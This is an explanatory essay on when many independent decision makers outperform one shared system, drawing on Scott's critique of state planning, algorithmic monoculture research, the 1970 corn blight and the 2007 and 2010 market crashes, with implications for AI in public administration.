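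Those figures left out serious problems. Officials competed to report the most villages, and a few truckloads of angry people left beside surveyors' stakes counted as a village. Roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming. Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975, though drought also contributed. Nyerere was dismayed when he learned of the violence, but he called it absurd to treat such cases as typical.

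The government had earlier shut down an experiment it might have learned from. In the Ruvuma region, fifteen villages had formed their own association and developed communal farming in different ways. Nyerere had praised one of the villages as a model. But when officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested through their association, and in 1968 the party banned the association and seized its assets.

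Scott argued that a full disaster requires four conditions. The state must make society legible to officials. Its leaders must hold a "high-modernist ideology", his term for an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically. The state must be authoritarian enough to impose the design by force, and civil society must be too weak to resist. Tanzania suffered less than the Soviet Union partly because its state was weaker and its peasants could flee, smuggle and delay complying. Scott did not oppose all planning, and he noted that large companies also simplify things, although their simplifications have to be profitable. But profits can hide an error for decades, as they did in the German forests.

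### Central successes and scattered failures

Scott chose cases that had gone wrong, so we can't infer from his book how often central schemes fail. The economist Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott opened with German forestry when he could have used England's agricultural revolution, in which farmers learned from systematic experiments how to rotate crops and maintain the soil. Paul Seabright, reviewing *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books, complains that Scott rarely makes clear whether a scheme merely disappointed its supporters or did more harm than good. Seabright credits modern hygiene and public health with almost all of the large fall in infant mortality, and these depend on the kind of general, standardized knowledge that Scott distrusts.

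*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that Scott should have blamed authoritarian rule first among the four conditions. It compares them to a list of causes of wildfires that includes dry brush, strong winds and a committed arsonist, with the arsonist representing authoritarian rule. China and Tanzania fit this criticism well. But democracies can persist with a bad scheme too, as Australia did with Robodebt, its automated system for recovering welfare debts.

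The World Health Organization's smallpox eradication campaign was among the most centralized efforts in public health, and it succeeded. The intensified campaign began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The original plan relied on mass vaccination. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for this, so his team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped outbreaks with far fewer doses, and the campaign's leaders adopted it widely.

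They also gave people a reason to report bad news. Local health officials had often hidden outbreaks to avoid blame, but the campaign in India eventually offered cash rewards for reporting a case. During a severe epidemic in Bihar in 1974, the state's health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. An Indian doctor objected in front of him, comparing the search for cases to pouring water on the house that is burning. The minister let the work continue, whereas Peng's objection, also made in a meeting, had ended his career.

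People who decide separately can also make the same mistake. For decades, doctors and childcare books in many countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence available by 1970 would have revealed the danger. They estimated that acting on it then might have prevented at least 50,000 deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Millions of parents decided separately, but each family and doctor saw too few deaths to detect the pattern. Researchers found it by pooling records, and national campaigns then changed what parents did.

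### Would AI tell a ruler the truth?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make an autocrat's information problem worse, even though an AI system would not exaggerate a harvest for fear of demotion or prison, as an official might. Rulers who suppress elections and open debate lose the usual ways of learning what people think. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, appears to offer them a substitute because it could estimate whether people like a policy without a vote.

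But the data still come from people who have reasons to be afraid. Citizens censor themselves and officials adjust their figures. If the ruler acts on the results, people adapt again, and the next set of data may be even more flattering. An AI system trained on the communes' reports in 1958 would probably have confirmed the claimed harvest of 375 million tonnes. Farrell and colleagues expect leaders to miss much of this bias and to find it hard to correct even when they notice it. The researchers think AI also damages feedback in democracies, by spreading disinformation and by turning prejudices hidden in data into confident false claims.

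Dictators may also choose advisers who make the problem worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he later falls. He therefore values loyalty more than competence in his subordinates, which makes bad decisions more likely. A capable AI adviser with no political ambitions could weaken this effect, because the ruler would no longer have to trade competence for loyalty. But a ruler who punishes ministers for bad news can also punish the engineers who build and run the AI.

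Evidence from China suggests that better sensing can help. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues reported in 2022 that when the government automated air-quality monitoring, recorded levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 percent. Local officials had apparently been under-reporting pollution, and automation gave the central government a more accurate picture without a free press or elections. But officials still had an incentive to cheat. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to lower the readings, and a court convicted them in 2017.

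Satellites and AI could also have helped in 1959, when planners needed a year or more to check a harvest. Faster checks might have let them adjust the quotas in time. If Meng and colleagues are right, that could have prevented about a third or more of the deaths. Measurements of the standing crop would also have helped show whether missing grain was in a peasant's cellar or had never grown. Mao could suspect Peng's motives, but he would have had more trouble explaining away images of thin fields in a dozen provinces. He could still have ignored the images, and better sensors alone would not have lifted the bans on private grain, trade and travel.

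Better monitoring could even have made the famine deadlier. Peasants survived partly by eating unripe crops from the fields, which was illegal, and by trading on the black market. Tanzanians limited the damage from their government's policy by slipping away from the new villages. In each case people could evade a bad policy because the state could not watch them closely enough to stop them. A government that used AI to enforce its rules might stop such evasion well before it accepted that the rules were wrong.

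## When do many independent decision makers do better than one shared system?

The planning disasters of the last century mostly involved rulers who silenced people, but a shared AI system could spread a mistake without anyone being silenced, because every office gets the same answer. Separate decision makers may keep a mistake small, expose it by disagreeing, and reach a combined judgement more accurate than any one person's. These three advantages depend on different conditions, and public administration meets some of them much better than others.

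### Keeping a mistake small

Suppose that 1,000 benefit offices each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 offices will misread it, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 1 in 500. If all the offices rely on one system with the same 1 percent chance of error, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them misreads the rule and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. Both arrangements produce 10 errors on average, but only the shared system carries a realistic risk that every office will be wrong at once.

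This matters if harm grows faster than the number of errors. Tribunals, charities and relatives may be able to help the people wrongly refused by ten offices, but not those wrongly refused by a thousand in the same month. If harm grew with the square of the number of offices in error, the shared system's expected harm would be about 90 times that of the independent offices. Its chance of error would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000 to make up for that. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes a similar tension in banking. A bank that spreads its investments lowers its own chance of failing, but if many banks spread theirs in similar ways, the same losses can hit them all at once.

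A shared system is safer when a single error anywhere would be a disaster. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment, at least one of them almost certainly will, whereas a shared review system with the same error rate has only a 1 percent chance of doing so. A single error is rarely disastrous in benefits, licensing or taxation, so separate offices are usually better there because they limit how far each error spreads. This works only if the offices' mistakes are reasonably independent, but nobody has to compare or combine their decisions.

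### Exposing a mistake

Disagreement exposes more errors when decision makers are more independent. Suppose two caseworkers judge the same 100 yes-or-no claims and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, they both err on 1 claim and disagree on 18. A supervisor who re-examines those 18 will catch 9 of each caseworker's 10 mistakes.

Now suppose the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. A correlation of 0 means one caseworker's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means they always err on the same claims. At 0.5, they disagree on only 9 claims and give the same wrong answer on 5 or 6, so more than half of each caseworker's mistakes stay hidden. In general, if both have an error rate of p, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of claims, which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

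In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some of the same submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reports that in both years, about half of the papers one committee accepted were not accepted by the other. With only one committee, the organizers would not have known how much of their selection was due to chance. The comparison did not show which committee was right, and it could not reveal a prejudice that both shared.

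The organizers of a single conference ran this test, so exposing errors does not require a permanent polyculture, in which different decision makers use different methods. A ministry with one shared system could send 2 percent of claims to examiners who do not see the system's answer. But a hundred independent offices may learn nothing from their disagreements if nobody compares their decisions. Parents and doctors had the same problem with babies' sleeping positions, because researchers could see the pattern only after they pooled the records.

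### Combining many judgements

The classic mathematical argument for many decision makers is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. It applies when a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each member has the same chance above one half of being right, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent.

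If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of 11 members is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Real voters are rarely independent. A secret ballot stops them from influencing one another's votes, but they may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Suppose each juror has a 70 percent chance of being right in the 90 percent of trials where the evidence is sound, and a 30 percent chance in the other 10 percent, where a convincing witness lies. A single juror is right 66 percent of the time overall. A huge jury is right in nearly all the sound trials and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 90 percent. Dietrich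 and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised theorem along these lines, in which large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

For numerical judgements, such as how many hours of home care a patient needs, there is a simple formula. Suppose N judges make errors with the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the judges' average is:

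σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding judges shrinks the part of the error unique to each judge, but the shared part, σ²ρ, remains. The panel is therefore worth only N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that this number can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, 100 judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, and another thousand would add almost nothing. The table shows how many independent judges a panel is worth at different correlations.

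| Correlation ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This also applies to AI systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine leading models were worth about two independent votes.

Adding evaluators to a panel can also make its scores more consistent without making them much less biased. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores removes only about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's, so the panel's scores look much more reliable than they are. If every available evaluator has the same bias, averaging does not reduce it at all.

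### When one better judge beats a hundred

Suppose officials estimate how many hours of home care a person needs, and each is typically off by 10 hours (the standard deviation of their errors). If 100 officials estimate independently, their average is typically off by 1 hour, so a central system would have to be ten times as accurate as one official to match it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically off by about 7.1 hours, and a central system that is typically off by 7 hours would be more accurate.

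*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's. A government choosing between its officials and a good AI system needs a stricter test, because it is comparing the officials' combined judgement with the AI system's, not with a random official's.

Separate offices also usually don't combine their judgements. If 100 offices each handle their own patients, nobody averages the 100 estimates, and each patient gets the 10-hour error of whichever official handles the case. A shared system that is typically off by 9 hours would be more accurate for the average patient, though less accurate than an average of independent officials' estimates. Most benefit, tax and licensing decisions are also made separately, without averaging. Having many decision makers therefore improves accuracy mainly where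 some institution pools their views, such as an appeal panel, a second medical opinion or, in some cases, a market.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies a case in which competition partly pools independent judgments. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second firm takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

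Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire if the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
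|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, down from 6.21 when neither used it. The firm that hires second must then take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion and sometimes find a good candidate the first firm overlooked. The firms' combined total is highest when only one uses the algorithm, because they then have both a more accurate ranking and a second opinion.

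Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the loss from sharing an algorithm to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver. Their theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The loss appears only if the algorithm is slightly better than the humans. If it is much better, both firms gain by sharing it.

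The known losses are mostly small. In one example the firms lose about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, the value of each hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of rankings the effect vanishes, and under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. But the loss occurs in ordinary conditions, with no sudden failure to draw attention to it, so firms could put up with it for years. The model of competing firms also fits research funders choosing among the same proposals and ministries recruiting from the same graduates fairly well. It doesn't fit benefit offices, because they don't compete for claimants.

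### Many employers and many applicants

The advantage of independent judgement can become much larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value that firms can estimate only with random error. In an algorithmic monoculture, every firm sees the same estimate, while in a polyculture each firm makes its own, with independent errors of the same typical size. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, which settles at the level that exactly fills the available jobs.

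In the polyculture, an applicant gets a job if her highest estimate across all firms clears the cutoff. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but a single estimate has a 25 percent chance of ranking Bob higher. With many firms, both will probably get a very lucky estimate somewhere, and their luckiest errors will be about the same size. Alice's highest estimate will then probably be above Bob's, because she is the better candidate. As the number of firms grows, they collectively hire almost exactly the best applicants, even though each firm's estimates may be poor. In the monoculture, extra firms add no new information, so they don't reduce hiring mistakes.

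This result requires very large errors to be rare, as they are in a bell curve. Peng and Garg later showed that if extreme errors are common enough, the polyculture chooses almost at random, because the highest estimate mostly reflects one firm's extreme error.

Not all applicants benefit from the polyculture. In the monoculture, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets her first choice. Submitting more applications gives no advantage there, but in the polyculture each application is another chance of a lucky estimate. Peng and Garg note that in the 2021–22 US college admissions cycle, students who sent 15 or more applications through a common system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. The model fits university admissions reasonably well, but a disability claim usually goes to only one office, so the claimant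 has no second estimate that might be more favorable.

### Does a shared system shut more people out?

The best-known objection to algorithmic monoculture is that someone whom the shared algorithm rates badly may be unable to find work with any employer, like the earlier customer whom every insurer rejected. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) is one of the works that raised this concern. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects it. Raghavan also co-authored the two-firm model, so he had already considered the costs of sharing an algorithm.

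Their main reply is that the number of jobs stays the same, so the algorithms affect who goes without work but not how many people do. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people end up without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom the first firm passes over may be next on the list when the second firm hires.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that one algorithm is more likely than 90 to be biased against a whole group. They find that the risk to a group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while a polyculture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, the monoculture is safe, but a polyculture could still exclude a group by accident, because people can miss out without every algorithm ranking them last. Someone whom all 90 algorithms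 rank second could still be jobless if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan add that investigators may find discrimination more easily in one ranking than in the combined effects of 90.

This is convincing for jobs, university places and other opportunities with a fixed supply. It is much less convincing for public benefits, since a disability allowance normally has no quota and everyone who qualifies should receive it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under a polyculture, but they object that this assumes extra jobs, whereas a benefit system can make extra awards.

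Suppose a family can keep its home if any one of three programmes helps it, and each programme wrongly refuses 10 percent of eligible families. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse 1 eligible family in 1,000. If they share a system that makes the same mistakes for all of them, all three refuse 1 in 10. The total number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, but with the shared system they all fall on the same families. Hedden and Raghavan recognize that settings without scarcity can differ, giving film awards as an example, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

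### How much can firms lose if they choose for themselves?

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about accuracy more seriously, but they think the models overstate it. Both the two-firm model and the matching-market model assume that separate evaluators make independent errors. But real hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data and read the same CVs. By the correlation formula, these correlated errors shrink the benefit of having many judges. The fair comparison is therefore between a shared system and human decision makers as they are, who may already make many of the same mistakes.

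Their next reply is that firms can look for independent advice if they would benefit from it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that when each firm chooses its own source of advice and no firm can gain by switching on its own, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total.

The proof compares the candidates firms hire with those they would hire in the best arrangement. If earlier firms have already taken candidates worth at least half of the best total, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, more than half of that total is still available when the firms get their turns. Each firm could have done at least as well as in the best arrangement by switching to the source of advice it would have used there. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms together must be getting at least that much.

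The guarantee assumes that no candidate has negative value and that, for any two candidates, each source is more likely to rank them correctly than not. It weakens if the sources are biased and disappears if the bias is unlimited. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the option of sharing an algorithm does only modest harm. They say losses are usually much smaller than half, which fits the small effects in the two-firm examples. But losing half would still be an enormous loss, so the theorem alone is not very reassuring.

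It is even less reassuring for public administration. A local benefit office usually cannot reject the ministry's system and buy a different one. Even if it could, it would have little reason to, because mistakes mostly harm the claimants, whereas a firm that hires the wrong person bears the loss itself.

### Packing many judges into one system

The best reply to the accuracy objection is that a shared system can contain many judges. An ensemble is a single system that combines the outputs of several different models or judges. In principle, it can use all the information a polyculture has and give every firm the same answer.

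Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates. They drew each candidate's true value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate of that value had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own independent estimate. In the ensemble, all firms saw the average of the polyculture firms' estimates. The ensemble hired the best candidates, the polyculture came close behind, and the ordinary monoculture did worst. The ranking was the same when firms hired one after another and when firms, each with ten jobs, made offers at the same time.

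With 25 firms, for instance, the average of their estimates has a typical error of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a single estimate. The polyculture contains the same information, but each firm uses only its own part. The errors in this test are fully independent, which is the best case for the ensemble. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble's typical error would be about 0.36, still below the 0.5 of a single estimate.

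An ensemble suits public administration better than a market of rival algorithms because it gives each claimant several opinions without requiring her to apply several times. It can also help expose errors if the agency records disagreements among the members instead of keeping only their average. But when the combined judgement is wrong, it is wrong in every office. Ensembles may also be expensive or impractical to build, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, since someone has to keep producing the independent judgements they combine.

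### Giving up too early on the better option

The decision makers discussed so far judge options without learning from the results. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may explore too little. The bakers in the earlier example, who all follow the same forecast, illustrate this problem, and Hedden and Raghavan state it precisely in a theorem.

People arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each of which succeeds with some fixed but unknown probability. For example, an employment service might choose between two training courses for each jobseeker. Everyone starts with the same few results from both options and is "greedy", always picking the option with the better record so far. In the monoculture, each person sees all earlier results, while in the polyculture, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results. At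 the end, an observer collects all the results and picks the option that looks better.

Greedy choosers drop the better course if it has a run of bad luck at the start. They then get no new results that could correct their impression, so they may never go back to it. Suppose that, given the initial results, a single group that shares all its information has a 20 percent chance of getting stuck on the worse course. The chance that five separate groups all get stuck is then 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If even one group settles on the better course while another settles on the worse one, the observer eventually has plenty of results from both. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is always more likely to miss the better course. In their simulations with 1,000 choices, more groups also meant fewer failures.

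This result holds only if people always choose the option that currently looks best and can do so regardless of what others pick. Many online platforms already explore by showing some results that they do not expect to be the best. A few people who ignore the recommendations, or whose tastes differ enough, can also supply the missing information. In hiring, firms have to explore to some extent because they cannot all employ the same person.

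Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm saw how everyone's hires performed. The polyculture still made better hires than an ordinary monoculture, and it left an outside observer better able to identify the best candidates afterwards. An ensemble that began with all the firms' initial information made much better hires than either, and the observer learned about as much from it as from the polyculture.

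Public services often fit the conditions of the theorem better than hiring does. A thousand offices can all send jobseekers to the same course, and officials who must justify each decision have good reason to choose whatever has the best record. A ministry with a shared system could avoid the trap by running deliberate trials, as the bakery chain could, but it would have to defend sending some jobseekers to the course that currently looks worse. Separate offices get some variety without planning it, but the theorem assumes an observer who collects all their results. Without one, an office may find the better course and use it for years without the office in the next town hearing about it.

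## What do crop epidemics and trading crashes reveal about shared weaknesses?

In 1970 American farmers could choose among many corn hybrids from competing seed companies, but most shared a hidden weakness to one fungus. In August 2007 several investment funds lost large sums in the same few days, although each had built its own trading models. In both cases, the number of separate choices was a poor measure of how independent they were.

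### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines. They have to stop one line from pollinating itself, and for decades they hired workers to pull off its pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Breeders then found a plant in Texas that produced no working pollen because of its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which plants inherit from their mothers. Breeders could add this cytoplasm to almost any line without changing the genes in its nucleus, which saved companies the cost of removing tassels. Bauer estimated in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 contained this cytoplasm.

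The protein that made these plants sterile also made them vulnerable to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Counting hybrids could not reveal this weakness. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, warned in spring 1970 that the variety among inbred lines hid a common weakness.

There had been earlier signs. Scientists in the Philippines discovered the new strain in 1961 (Bruns, 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*). In Wisconsin, Deane Arny and a colleague planted pairs of inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to disease (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). Farmers in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa found scattered fields of badly infected corn in 1969. But seed companies grow each year's seed the year before,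 so by the time Hooker gave his warning, it was too late to replace most of the 1970 crop.

The blight spread through the southeastern states between February and June. Damp winds carried its spores north, and by late August the blight had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Bauer reports that the average yield fell from a July forecast of 83.1 bushels per acre to 71.7, and puts the national loss at about 15 percent, though drought caused part of it. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts the loss at 16 percent, worth about $8 billion today.

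The shared cytoplasm determined how much corn could fail together, but the actual loss was much smaller because the fungus also needed warm, damp weather. Drought held it back in the western Corn Belt. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compared each county's yield with its expected yield and found very poor harvests in the southeast and the southern Corn Belt, but normal or better ones in the north and west.

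Recovery was possible because breeders still had lines with normal cytoplasm. Companies had needed to keep them all along because a sterile line cannot reproduce without pollen from a fertile line with the same nuclear genes. They went back to removing tassels by hand. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the replacement hybrids performed less well but resisted the disease. In 1971 farmers outside the Deep South planted 5 to 20 percent more resistant seed than expected, especially where the blight had been worst. Bauer nevertheless credits the weather most for that year's record yields, because a cool, dry period from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus.

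Sidik points out in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the epidemic destroyed more calories than the potato blight behind Ireland's Great Famine of the 1840s. Americans did not starve, because they fed most of their corn to animals and had plenty of other food. In Ireland, about a million people died. Farmers there grew potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, so the plants of each variety were clones. About three million people ate little besides potatoes and were too poor to buy other food, and government relief was inadequate.

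### Growing mixtures

Experiments show that mixing crop varieties can reduce disease. In the best-known one, reported in 2000, Youyong Zhu and colleagues worked with farmers across whole townships in Yunnan, China. The farmers planted single rows of a valuable sticky rice, susceptible to the fungal disease rice blast, between groups of four rows of resistant hybrid rice. Blast on the sticky rice was 94 percent less severe than in fields where it grew alone, and its yield was 89 percent higher. Many of the fungus's spores landed on plants they could not infect.

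Farmers later extended the method to 1.57 million hectares, where blast was 67 percent less severe than in monocultures, according to *Crop Diversity for Yield Increase*. Mixing mainly benefits the more susceptible variety. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* reports a smaller trial in which mixing cut infection in a susceptible variety from 22 to 9 percent but made no significant difference to infection in the more resistant variety grown beside it.

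A mixture does not always outyield the best single variety. *Mix and manage* tested wheat under heavy disease for three years without fungicide. The most resistant variety yielded most when planted alone, at 2,822 kilograms per hectare, although two mixtures containing it did about as well. Farmers who plant only the best variety may therefore lose no yield until the fungus adapts to it.

Central planners can also create variety on purpose. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how Japan's Niigata prefecture turned its most prized rice into a set of lines that taste the same but resist different strains of blast. Farmers planted them on 94,000 hectares in 2005, and officials adjust the seed mixture as they detect new strains. A government could similarly require several AI systems to apply the same law using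 different methods and data.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Texas cytoplasm spread much as a shared AI model might. Each company had a good reason to adopt it, no authority imposed it, and customers who switched brands usually got it again. The Wisconsin experiment also suggests that researchers can look for shared weaknesses by changing one component, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the failures follow it.

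Unlike a crop fungus, most AI mistakes do not multiply, spread from one place to another or evolve to attack whatever is most common. If a benefit office in one town misreads a rule, the error does not spread to the office in the next town. The closest parallel is a deliberate attack, because someone who finds a way to trick a popular model can reuse the trick against every organization that relies on that model.

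The comparison is also misleading because software errors can be faster to fix than crop disease but harder to detect. A supplier can sometimes correct software in a day, whereas corn growers had to wait a season for new seed. However, anyone walking through an infected field could see the brown spots on the leaves, while a wrongly refused benefit claim may look just like a correctly refused one.

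Financial markets resemble crops in that one firm's mistake can harm others. When a fund sells in a hurry, it lowers the prices of assets that similar funds also own.

### August 2007

Quantitative funds use statistical models to choose investments. Many held "market-neutral" portfolios, buying some shares and betting against an equal value of others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful funds suffered severe losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30 percent of its value.

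The funds kept their trades secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple strategy similar to the funds' own. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Without borrowed money, the strategy lost 1.2 percent on Tuesday, 2.8 percent on Wednesday and 2.9 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.9 percent on Friday. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market fall cannot explain the losses on those days.

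Khandani and Lo proposed this sequence:

1. At least one large fund quickly sold off its portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages.
2. Its trades moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which lost money even though nothing had changed at the companies whose shares they held.
3. Those funds had borrowed heavily, so they cut their own positions to limit the risk. This moved prices further in the same direction.
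4. The pressure eased by Friday, and prices rebounded.

The rebound is good evidence that forced trading had moved prices, since bad news about the companies would not have disappeared overnight. In a 2011 follow-up, Khandani and Lo found signs that funds had begun unwinding similar portfolios in July. They also found that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had temporarily pulled back starting on 8 August. This evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' own records for either study.

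Borrowing amplifies the third step. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its investors' money and borrows enough to hold $8 billion of shares. If prices fall by 2 percent, it loses $160 million and has $840 million left. To return to eight dollars of shares for every dollar of its own, it has to sell $1.12 billion of shares into a falling market, reducing its holdings to $6.72 billion.

The danger grows with the number of funds that hold the same shares. Suppose each dollar of sales lowers prices enough to make one such fund sell another 20 cents' worth. Those sales force further, smaller ones, so an initial $1 sale leads to $1.25 of sales in total, and the fund could look safe when examined alone. If four identical funds hold the shares, each dollar forces 80 cents of new sales and the total reaches $5. With a fifth fund, each dollar would force another full dollar of sales, and the selling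 would continue until something else stopped it.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction of the crash that September.

The market was already falling that afternoon because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500. The company's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

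High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts at first but were selling them by 2:41. They also traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in many lasting buyers. The mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the contract's price fell by more than 5 percent.

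At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contract's price soon began to recover. But the disruption had spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had stopped trading or offered much worse prices because the sudden price moves had triggered their safety limits. With few real offers left, some orders went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in some companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

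The official account may be incomplete. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had not changed how they traded when prices fell. US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, over large orders he placed that day and meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, though researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

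The 2007 losses were possible mainly because of a shared strategy. Speed mattered much less, since the episode lasted for days. In 2010 the first large seller was not following the same strategy as the high-frequency traders, but many automated traders reacted to danger in similar ways, by selling what they held or withdrawing from the market, and speed left people almost no time to intervene. Feedback through prices made both episodes worse. Banks that share a credit model might face similar feedback, though benefit offices that share a faulty rule do not. If the banks all refuse loans to one industry, some of its firms may fail, which would seem to confirm the model's forecast.

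### What circuit breakers can stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far. The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders time to notice that the price made little sense. The market-wide circuit breaker, introduced after the 1987 crash, was not triggered because it required a fall of at least 10 percent. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares, later replaced them with limits on how far a share's price could move, and lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7 percent. Market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times during the pandemic sell-off of March 2020.

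Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to value many of the funds. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It ended trading early on two of its first four days, and China then abandoned it. Investors may have rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

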